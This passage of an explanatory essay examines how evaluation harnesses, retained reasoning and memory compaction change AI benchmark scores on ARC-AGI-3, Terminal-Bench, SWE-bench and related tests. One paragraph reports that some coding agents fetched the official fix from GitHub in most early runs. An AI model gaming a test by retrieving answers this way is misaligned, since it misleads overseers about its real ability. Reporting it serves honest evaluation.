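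HLE is also an odd choice for measuring how well a model searches, since it doesn't score searching. Han and colleagues recommend tests designed for the purpose, such as BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online. But BrowseComp also partly measures memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a similar test that uses only facts from the previous 90 days, which models are unlikely to have learned in training. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored below 2% on it without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. When a model with search does well on older questions, it may be using the web mainly to confirm what it remembers.

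## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores, depending on what it may remember

Aids that only give back what a model has already seen or thought can change its score even more than a web page or a calculator, which gives it something new. On a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the software discarded its private reasoning after each move and deleted old moves to save space, and 98.6% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves.

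### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests of how well AI learns new things, built 135 games and made 25 public. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to learn each game by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

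The score for a level depends on the number of actions the player took, a, and a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level the first time they saw the game. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can't get more than 66.7% for the game. The final score is the average across games. ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, so reasoning steps and tool calls don't lower the score.

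A score of 100% is better than most people would do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public. Its claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people finished each one. Only 2 of the 12 people who tried one public game finished it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored only 0.5%.

### What the model sees before each move

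Suppose a model is about to make its 13th move. Before the 12th, it reasoned privately that clicking the blue square turns a wall, and that the wall needs two more turns to open a path. Its visible reply contained only the click.

Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model now gets a record of earlier screens and its own visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It can see that it clicked the blue square and that the wall turned, but it has to work out its plan again unless it wrote the plan in its visible reply, where the instructions invite it to put anything it will need later. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most 42 screens, and a single move can produce several if something on the grid is animated.

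The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer offers for managing long conversations. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from the 12th move available at the 13th. Compaction replaces old turns with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

Astra took good notes when it had to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a shorthand that Astra invented as it played. For example, the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces.

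### Astra's scores at six effort levels

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran Astra on 55 games that it keeps unpublished. Users can set how much private reasoning Astra does before it replies, and ARC Prize tried every setting with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
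| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

OpenAI announced the 99.9% score, which comes from a different effort level than the 62.7% people often compare it with. The adapter added 35.9 points at "max" effort and 45.1 at "high".

With the adapter at "max", Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall.

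At the "none" setting (bottom row), Astra presumably does little or no private reasoning, so the adapter has almost no reasoning to retain. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, which suggests that most of the 61.5-point gap at this setting comes from summarising the early part of a game instead of deleting it.

Oddly, the model also scored twice as high under the Standard harness with reasoning set to "none" as it did at "low". This may be because a model that can't reason privately works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" some of the reasoning is private and is lost. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and it runs each test only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

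OpenAI's next version of the model, GPT-6.2, did slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists its score as 100.00%, dated 17 November 2026, but doesn't name the harness.

The list makes it easy to compare the wrong figures. It gives 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score used the Standard harness and the September score used the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 in two months.

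### The argument over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize began with a single setup, in which it told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn but didn't suggest using the reply for notes. By June, it had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only the action. It then explicitly invited models to carry context forward, as its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. It didn't retest the six models already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of those early scores may therefore be low partly because the models reasoned outside their replies, and the harness erased that reasoning before the next turn.

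When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could work on unsolved mathematical problems could fail at games most people can beat. OpenAI wondered too, and after reading ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 attempts by earlier models, it reviewed some of Sol's attempts in the same way.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's confusion to the harness. Sol had to work out the game again at every move and was also losing its record of early moves. When OpenAI reran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

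OpenAI argued that these settings were the normal ones. It trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex also keep them. A harness that deletes them puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from unpublished ones. ARC Prize has said in one place that the public games are easier and in another that they are harder, so nobody can reliably convert one score into the other.

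François Chollet, who designed the test, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not allowed, but that general settings a company offers to all its customers were. He conceded that letting each company use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize had good reasons for wanting a minimal setup. People can put a lot of their own intelligence into a harness. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. *ARC-AGI-3* also cites a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games without such help. Giving every model the same interface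 also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

The worry about human intelligence doesn't apply to the adapter, since neither retaining reasoning nor compaction adds anything about the games. The argument about comparison is better, but identical conditions aren't automatically fair, as Harding and Sharadin argued about prompts. Under the Standard harness, a model that has learned to think in private loses much more than one that habitually thinks out loud in its reply.

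ARC Prize now reports both scores. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same minimal interface, and the adapter is for measuring how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off unless it declares otherwise, and it avoids web search, which could leak the unpublished games. The higher score therefore doesn't come from giving Astra a Python interpreter, although a company could in principle run tools behind its own interface where ARC Prize can't see them.

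Any developer can switch on the features the adapter uses when working with OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize's software has an equivalent for Google's. Live Science's later *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* overstates its criticism by calling the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers.

### Losing a fact that you can't look up again

OpenAI had shown that memory mattered, but not which kind. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) investigated this question first with a controlled test and then with the games.

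In the test, an agent works through a series of routine steps. At some point it sees a fact, or clues from which it can derive one, and much later it has to pick that fact from ten options. In half of the episodes, the agent can spend a step looking the fact up again. Lencevicius ran 200 versions of each kind of episode with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. One harness kept the full history and another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens. These are the results for facts that the agent saw directly and that had dropped out of the shorter history by the time it needed them:

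| | Full history | Recent turns only |
|---|---|---|
| Fact can be looked up again | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Fact can't be looked up again | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

Luna looked the fact up when it could, with no loss beyond a little extra effort, but did no better than guessing when it couldn't. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, gave 200 correct answers when it could look the fact up. It gave none when it couldn't, because it declined to choose an option, whereas Luna usually guessed.

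The 15 isn't surprising by itself, since a model that has permanently lost a fact can't give it. The useful result is that the same deletion did no harm when the model could recover the fact.

Inviting Luna to take notes raised its score only from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in just 21.5% of episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those. When Lencevicius combined the invitation with summaries, Luna succeeded in 92% of episodes where it had derived the fact from clues and 43% where it had only seen it. Luna therefore seems to have been better at preserving its own conclusions than what it saw on the screen.

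The games fall between the two rows of the table. A model that forgets what a key does can press it again, but the press counts as an action, and taking twice as many actions as people do cuts the score for the level to a quarter. What the model learned on a finished level may be harder to recover, because it can no longer experiment on that level.

The shorter history also cost about three to four times as much, although it used fewer tokens. AI companies charge less for text they have just processed, but once the oldest turns are deleted, the rest no longer matches what they processed before. This may partly explain why Astra's Standard runs were so expensive.

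### Four games, one change at a time

For the second experiment, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, using ARC Prize's own software. The experiment tested the two official setups and two intermediate ones. Both intermediate setups used summaries instead of deletion and discarded the model's private reasoning, but only one kept the invitation to take notes. The adapter uses summaries and retains the reasoning, but doesn't invite the model to take notes.

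| Game | Standard | Summaries with invitation | Summaries alone | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The official setups' scores differ by about 63 points. Summaries alone recovered 43% of that gap, and adding retained private reasoning recovered the other 57%. Summaries with the invitation recovered 86% without retaining any private reasoning.

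The 86% and the 57% overlap, presumably because notes and retained reasoning preserve some of the same information. A model that writes its plan where the harness will keep it has less need of the plan in its retained reasoning. Nobody tested both together, so we don't know how much retained reasoning would help a model that was already taking notes.

These percentages are shaky, as Lencevicius says. They come from one model, with one counted run for each setup and game, on four of the games where the adapter was already known to help a lot. Two runs of FT09 under the Standard harness scored 58 and 18 with no deliberate change between them. On the same game with summaries alone, one run scored 71 before ending in an error, and Lencevicius replaced it with a run that scored 18. If we count the earlier run instead, summaries alone recover 65% of the gap and retained reasoning accounts for only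 35%.

The direction of the differences is more believable than their sizes. Summaries with the invitation beat the Standard harness in all four games, though only slightly in R11L. Astra also scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, which suggests that a model can do very well without retained reasoning if it doesn't lose the early part of the game.

ARC Prize's published runs of the same Gemini model on all 25 public games are also what we would expect if forgetting does more damage as a game goes on. In the first two levels of each game, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached with the Standard harness and 47 of 50 with the adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the adapter. But a run ends at the first level the model can't clear, so these figures mostly show where the runs stopped.

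### Is a model's own reasoning an aid?

TNW's title credits Astra's score to the harness rather than the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes nearly the opposite view, that the model was the same in both runs and the only change was how much of its own thinking it could keep.

They agree about what happened. The weights were the same, so the harness explains the 35.9-point difference at "max". That doesn't mean it explains the whole 98.6%. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but reached only 38.3% on the public games. Although those are different games, the gap is so large that most of it must come from Astra being a better model.

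If an aid is anything outside the weights that helps produce an answer, retained reasoning is an aid, because software stores the text and feeds it back to the network. By that definition, reasoning within a single move is also an aid, because a model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Astra reasons this way under the Standard harness too, and nobody says it needed an aid to choose its 12th move. The harness erases the text only when the move is over. If Astra had planned twelve moves in one reply, it could have used the same reasoning for all of them.

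The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same test, and it notes that its human testers had no scratch pad. But the testers did remember why they had made their last move. The Standard harness takes away a model's memory of its own thoughts, though it gives the model an exact record of recent screens and somewhere to write, which the testers didn't have.

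The Standard harness is still defensible. Deciding what is worth writing down is a skill, and a test that makes models rely on visible notes measures it. Anyone can also read those notes and see what the model carried from one move to the next. With the adapter, OpenAI's software preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so ARC Prize has to trust that it contains only the model's own thinking.

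Even so, retained reasoning within one game seems to be part of the model's thinking. The model produced it during that game from what it had seen, so nobody else deserves credit for it, whereas a harness's designers would deserve credit for a strategy they supplied. It is more like Inga's memory than Otto's notebook, because the model doesn't have to decide to write anything down. Compaction is closer to the notebook. The model may write the summary, but the developer's software controls when it does, and a poor summary loses information just as deletion does. Notes that a model carries from one task to another are different, because they can contain lessons it didn't learn in the current task.

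The adapter score is therefore the better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. Harding and Sharadin's account supports this, since it requires only that a model succeed reliably under one suitable set of conditions. The Standard score is more useful to someone whose software discards the model's reasoning. Some software still does this, which is partly why OpenAI advises developers to move from its older interface to the newer one.

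The boundary may also move. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts how step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, before OpenAI built it into a model called o1. Retained reasoning could also become part of the model. If companies stopped offering a way to switch it off, it would be fixed in every test, and by Harding and Sharadin's rule it would then count as part of the model, even if nobody had changed the weights.

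## Coding, science and game agents: splitting a score between model and harness

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how a change of harness affected one model's score, but not how much the same change would help another model or how much of the higher score is due to Astra itself. People who build agents for programming, research and games have tried to answer these questions by changing the model and the harness separately.

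### Every model in every harness

In a crossed design, testers run each model in each harness on the same tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, did this with five models and four harnesses. One of their tests was Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 63, that two of the models solved in two of the harnesses:

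| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The table yields three quantities:

- The model effect is the difference between the row averages. Astra solves 7 more tasks than Claude.
- The harness effect is the difference between the column averages. OpenHands comes out 5 tasks ahead of PI.
- The interaction is whatever these two effects leave unexplained. If nothing else mattered, Astra in PI would solve 31 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 32 tasks. It solved 38, so the interaction is +6. For Claude in PI it is −6.

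The model shifts scores by 3.5 from the average, the harness by 2.5 and the interaction between them by 6. Squaring these distances and dividing each by the total gives its share of the variation among the four scores. The interaction accounts for about two thirds, the model for 22% and the harness for 11%. Claude scores higher in OpenHands and Astra scores higher in PI, so which model is better at these tasks depends on the harness.

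The causes are mundane. PI sets no time limit on commands, and in 34 runs across two of the tests, the last command never finished and the agent was left waiting. Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands, which worked well with PI. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

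Each of these scores comes from a single attempt at every task, so Claude's lead of 5 tasks in OpenHands could be chance. Its deficit of 19 in PI is much harder to explain by chance. The effects also depend on which harnesses are in the table. In DeepSeek's harness, Claude solved 22 tasks and Astra 33. Replacing PI with that harness shrinks the model effect from 7 tasks to 3.

### A Shapley split

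Someone who wants to know how much of the 38 belongs to Astra still has no answer, because the interaction belongs to the pair. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a team produces among its members. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average of what it adds when it joins. With a model and a harness there are only two orders. If v stands for the score, then:

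model's share = ½ × [v(model) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(harness)]

In the earlier example of 100 factual questions, the model got 50 right alone and 80 right with the pages. Pages can't answer anything by themselves, so v(pages) is 0. The model's share is ½ × 50 + ½ × 80 = 65, and the pages get the other 15.

The rule is uninformative for agents, because neither part solves any tasks alone. Astra can't run a command without a harness, and PI has no commands to run without a model. Astra's share of their 38 tasks is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 38 = 19, and PI also gets 19. For Claude's 19 tasks, Claude and PI would get 9.5 each. The split is always half and half when neither part works alone, whether the harness is ten lines of code or the product of years of work, so it can't settle whose achievement the score is.

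(The split does change if one part can work alone. ARC Prize's harness that replays people's moves needs no model, so it would get all the credit for its score. But nobody needs a formula to see that.)

We could instead compare each part with a replacement. Suppose a team moves from Claude in OpenHands, which solved 36 tasks, to Astra in PI, which solved 38. If the team changes the model first, it loses 5 tasks and then gains 7 from the harness. If it changes the harness first, it loses 17 and then gains 19 from the model. Averaging the two orders gives the model +7 and the harness −5, the same sizes as the two effects in the table. The team might conclude from the −5 that PI was a mistake and move Astra back to OpenHands, where it would solve 7 fewer tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), treats performance as a property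 of the model and harness together, which seems right in a case like this.

### Corral: the model matters far more

When the interaction between model and harness is small, splitting a score between them can be more useful. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used Corral, a set of simulated research tasks in eight areas. In some tasks, an agent follows a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In the other, it calls tools in a fixed format.

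They also gave each model separate questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each area, then fitted a statistical model that predicts success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation this statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

The percentages show how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the harness in this particular collection of agents. The harness explains only 1.5% of that variation, but without any harness the agents would have scored zero. Corral's harnesses were both fairly simple loops around the same tools, while the versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more than a year apart. A study of three nearly equal models in a dozen very different harnesses would probably find that the harness explained more of the variation than the model.

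Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues is better evidence that harnesses can't fix everything. They copied steps from earlier successful runs into the model's context. On machine-learning tasks, one or two steps improved the results. When the task was to identify ions or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, only a nearly complete solution helped, and an engineer who could supply one would have little need for the agent.

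### SWE-bench: one model across harnesses, one harness across models

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in software projects. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers actually use, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The table gives the number of tasks that four of the models solved out of the 45 hardest, averaged over repeated runs:

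| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |

Switching from the worst harness to the best adds at most 6.5 tasks for any one model, while switching from the worst model to the best adds 23 to 27 in any one harness. The second gap is wide partly because the models range from one of Anthropic's strongest to a small open-weight one. But Liu and Han cite a similar pattern in another test, Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness.

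The repeated runs show that even the small differences between harnesses may not be real. At the median, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. With 45 tasks, a true difference of a dozen points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Many published claims about harnesses rest on smaller differences from single runs.

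A few differences did hold up, and they depended on the model. On the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that has hit the length limit. On the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Liu and Han also had to disable web access, because in early runs with it the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. If those runs had counted, a harness with a good browser could have raised an agent's score without any improvement in its programming.

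These results vary less than those from Terminal-Bench 4. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since a Terminal-Bench 4 task can run for eight hours, which gives a stuck command or a bad stopping rule more time to affect the score. Connecting a harness to a test is another source of error. In a study that Liu and Han describe, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

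### When the ranking survives

Most people look at a leaderboard to see which model is better, so they need to know whether the order would change in another harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for nine tests on one public leaderboard. Its measure, inter-scaffold reliability, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two harnesses would rank the same models similarly on the same tasks. It was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The estimates are rough because each test had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is from almost 0 to 0.58.

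The order tends to survive when the models' lasting differences are large compared with the interaction. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't affect it at all. This also limits what a longer test can do. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models could rise only to:

V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) / k]

Here V(model) is the variation between models that persists across harnesses, V(interaction) is the variation from particular pairings of model and harness, and k is the number of harnesses. If the two kinds of variation are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four, however many tasks are used. For Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

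The same leaderboard is very reliable at ranking complete systems, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. A system that does well because its model and harness happen to suit each other is still a good system, but it may not contain the best model.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a smaller test in which four models had to follow a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses. When the harness included a reviewer, one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly, the highest score of the four models. When it could find the rules only by searching, it handled 82.1% correctly, the lowest score of the four. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but a bank that tested the model in only one of these harnesses could easily choose badly.

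### What "agent performance" refers to

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that we can't know from the scores alone what has been compared. If both models ran in the same harness, the result compares the models, but only in that harness. If each team built its own harness, the result compares two complete systems. If the testers deliberately vary the conditions, they are measuring robustness, which is whether either kind of result still holds when the conditions change.

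They draw an analogy with motor racing, where testing an engine on a bench and timing a car on a track both give valid measurements, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better. They ask testers to state what the candidate is, which parts belong to it, and which other conditions they fixed and which they varied.

This would prevent a lot of confusion, including some of the arguments over Astra's scores, but it doesn't settle what should count as part of the candidate. A team could declare that its candidate is a model plus a harness full of hints about the test, and under these rules that would be a clear comparison of systems. To object to it, we need to consider what is in the harness and who put it there.

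### Who supplied the strategy

*ARC-AGI-3* treats authorship as the main issue. The test is meant to measure how well an AI handles problems that nobody prepared it for, so a score achieved with a harness written for the test also measures the intelligence of the harness's designers. Whether they built the harness around particular games they had seen or around games of this kind in general, the score can rise without the system getting better at anything else.

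The main evidence is the Duke University harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but did not improve it on another game. ARC Prize had researchers build such harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. But TR87 isn't one of the three known games it lists, though The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says it was known. If the researchers hadn't seen TR87, their strategy carried over to one new game and failed completely on another. That would still be a good reason not to judge a harness by one game, but it would be weaker evidence that such strategies never transfer.

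### General-purpose harnesses

Later harnesses did well on all the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one that has a model work somewhat like a scientist:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do in the game.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports the predictions that were wrong.
3. The harness searches within the program for a series of moves that reaches a goal the model has chosen. This uses up no moves in the real game.
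4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time, and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

The models that Zeng and colleagues tested scored 1.2–20.2% with ARC Prize's basic harness, 45.4–62.3% with ordinary coding harnesses, and 86.1–99.2% with Schema. NVIDIA reached 100% with AVO, an agent it had first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO adds a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck.

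| Harness | Model | Score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% and 0% | Two public games |
| Schema | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | 25 public games |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 25 public games |
| Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 55 unpublished games |

Anyone can play the public games, so the people who built Schema and AVO could have learned from them, even without meaning to. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores on these games, which ARC Prize doesn't normally check.

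Both harnesses have proved useful elsewhere, which suggests they contain more than tricks for one test. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games in Schema and 11 in a basic harness. AVO worked on graphics chips before it played games, although NVIDIA took some ideas for its game interface from VISTA, another team's ARC-AGI-3 harness. AVO scored 100%, while ARC Prize reports roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the gap to AVO because the reasoning settings and much else differed.

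A general harness can still do part of what a test is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore, work out the rules, choose goals and plan. In the Schema harness, the model works out the rules, but the harness finds the mistakes in them and does much of the planning. Zeng and colleagues removed these parts in turn, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 59.2% without the planning tools, 62.3% without the check against past moves, and 52.4% without the stop at the first unexpected result. It was 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of a program.

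Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can already understand unfamiliar games but need the right harness to use that ability. The evidence fits both this conclusion and ARC Prize's view that people supplied some of the skill. Astra later did about as well on the unpublished games with only its own reasoning and summaries, so it could apparently do for itself what Schema had to do for earlier models.

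### Harnesses that models write

If people object to a harness because a person wrote it, the obvious remedy is to let the model write it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Each model wrote a complete harness, then went through two rounds of playing five games with it, studying the record and revising the code, with no human edits. Lehmann and Vahdati tried each version on 20 other games that the model got no feedback from. They repeated the process 27 times, using nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

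Some harnesses scored zero and others nearly 100%, so at least some models could build a good one. Improving one was harder. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five games the models had studied and by 2.8 points on the other 20, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point loss to a 7.4-point gain for the latter. On those 20 games, 15 of the 27 harnesses got better and 12 got worse. The models never went back to an earlier version, although choosing the version that did best on the five studied games would have raised the average gain on the other 20 to 4.5 points.

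ARC Prize had worried that human designers would fit a harness to the games they had seen, and models evidently do the same. A harness can therefore be entirely the model's own work and still be of little use on a new game.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares repeatedly revising a harness with retrying the task. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with no access to the tests that decide whether a solution works. One attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average. When the model made five separate attempts and selected one as the best, it solved 72.3%. When it used the budget to revise one harness for all the tasks, it solved 67.4%. Retrying also beat revision when the methods could use the tests.

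The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, where a model that revised its harness for each game scored 80% higher than one that used the same budget to refine its play in a fixed harness. These games give feedback after every move, and each has its own rules to discover. A model that revises its harness for one game is perhaps better described as learning the game and writing down what it has learned as code.

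### Programs Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize saw this happen when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. Astra built new tools for every game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against the screen. This is close to Schema's method, except that Astra wrote the checking and planning tools itself. Strands Agents, which built its own harness on the PRO-LONG research, reports a score of 99.95% and says its agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games.

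ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested could not run code. That describes the score correctly, but it doesn't settle whether the maze program is any more Astra's own than one that someone had given it would be.

In one respect it clearly does, because the program contains the rules of the game, which Astra discovered by playing, and a good choice of what to compute. Nobody else supplied either, and the test is mainly meant to measure whether a model can work out the rules. If a designer had put the same program in the harness, Astra would only have had to run it. Astra would also get credit under the usual accounts, because its ability explains why the program is right.

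Although Astra wrote the program, that doesn't show it could have found the route by reasoning alone. The computer did the searching, as it did in the simulation of a million school classes, and a program can try thousands of routes without a mistake whoever wrote it. PRO-LONG's designers also deserve some credit for providing a place to run code, though they would deserve the same credit if Astra had written nothing useful.

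A tester could check how much the program shows about Astra by deleting the program and giving Astra the same game in a new session, with somewhere to run code but no files. If Astra usually writes a working program again in about as many moves, it still has the ability that produced the first one, and losing the file matters little. If it succeeds only once in ten attempts, the file preserves a lucky find. A program written by someone else would fail this check unless Astra could also have written it, and in that case it hardly matters who wrote it.

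Whether a file counts as an aid can also depend on which model uses it. If a weaker model receives Astra's maze program and uses it to get past the guards, the program is an aid to that model, just as if a person had written it.

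## Continual-ARC: the same lessons kept as notes or trained into the weights

A weaker model that borrows Astra's maze program can get past the guards only while it has the file. If it had learned to get past them through training, it wouldn't need the file. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares these two ways of passing on a lesson, using a benchmark that scores saved notes and changed weights on the same scale.

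### Paying for hints

The benchmark came out in November 2026 and mostly uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest test in the series that now includes the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each type of puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. For example, one rule produces the original grid and three rotated copies of it. The model sees a grid and a label for the puzzle type, and must produce the right output grid.

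The label doesn't help the first time a model sees a puzzle type, so the model usually has to ask for hints, each of which is another grid of the same type with its correct output. The model loses 1 point for each hint and each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and loses the full 16 points if it fails to solve the puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle after two hints and one wrong answer loses 3 points, or about 19% of the 16.

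The model works through a stream of 200 puzzles of 25 types. Each type comes up eight times, always with a new grid and sometimes after more than a hundred other puzzles. A saved answer is therefore useless, but a model that had kept the rule for that type could solve the puzzle without paying for anything.

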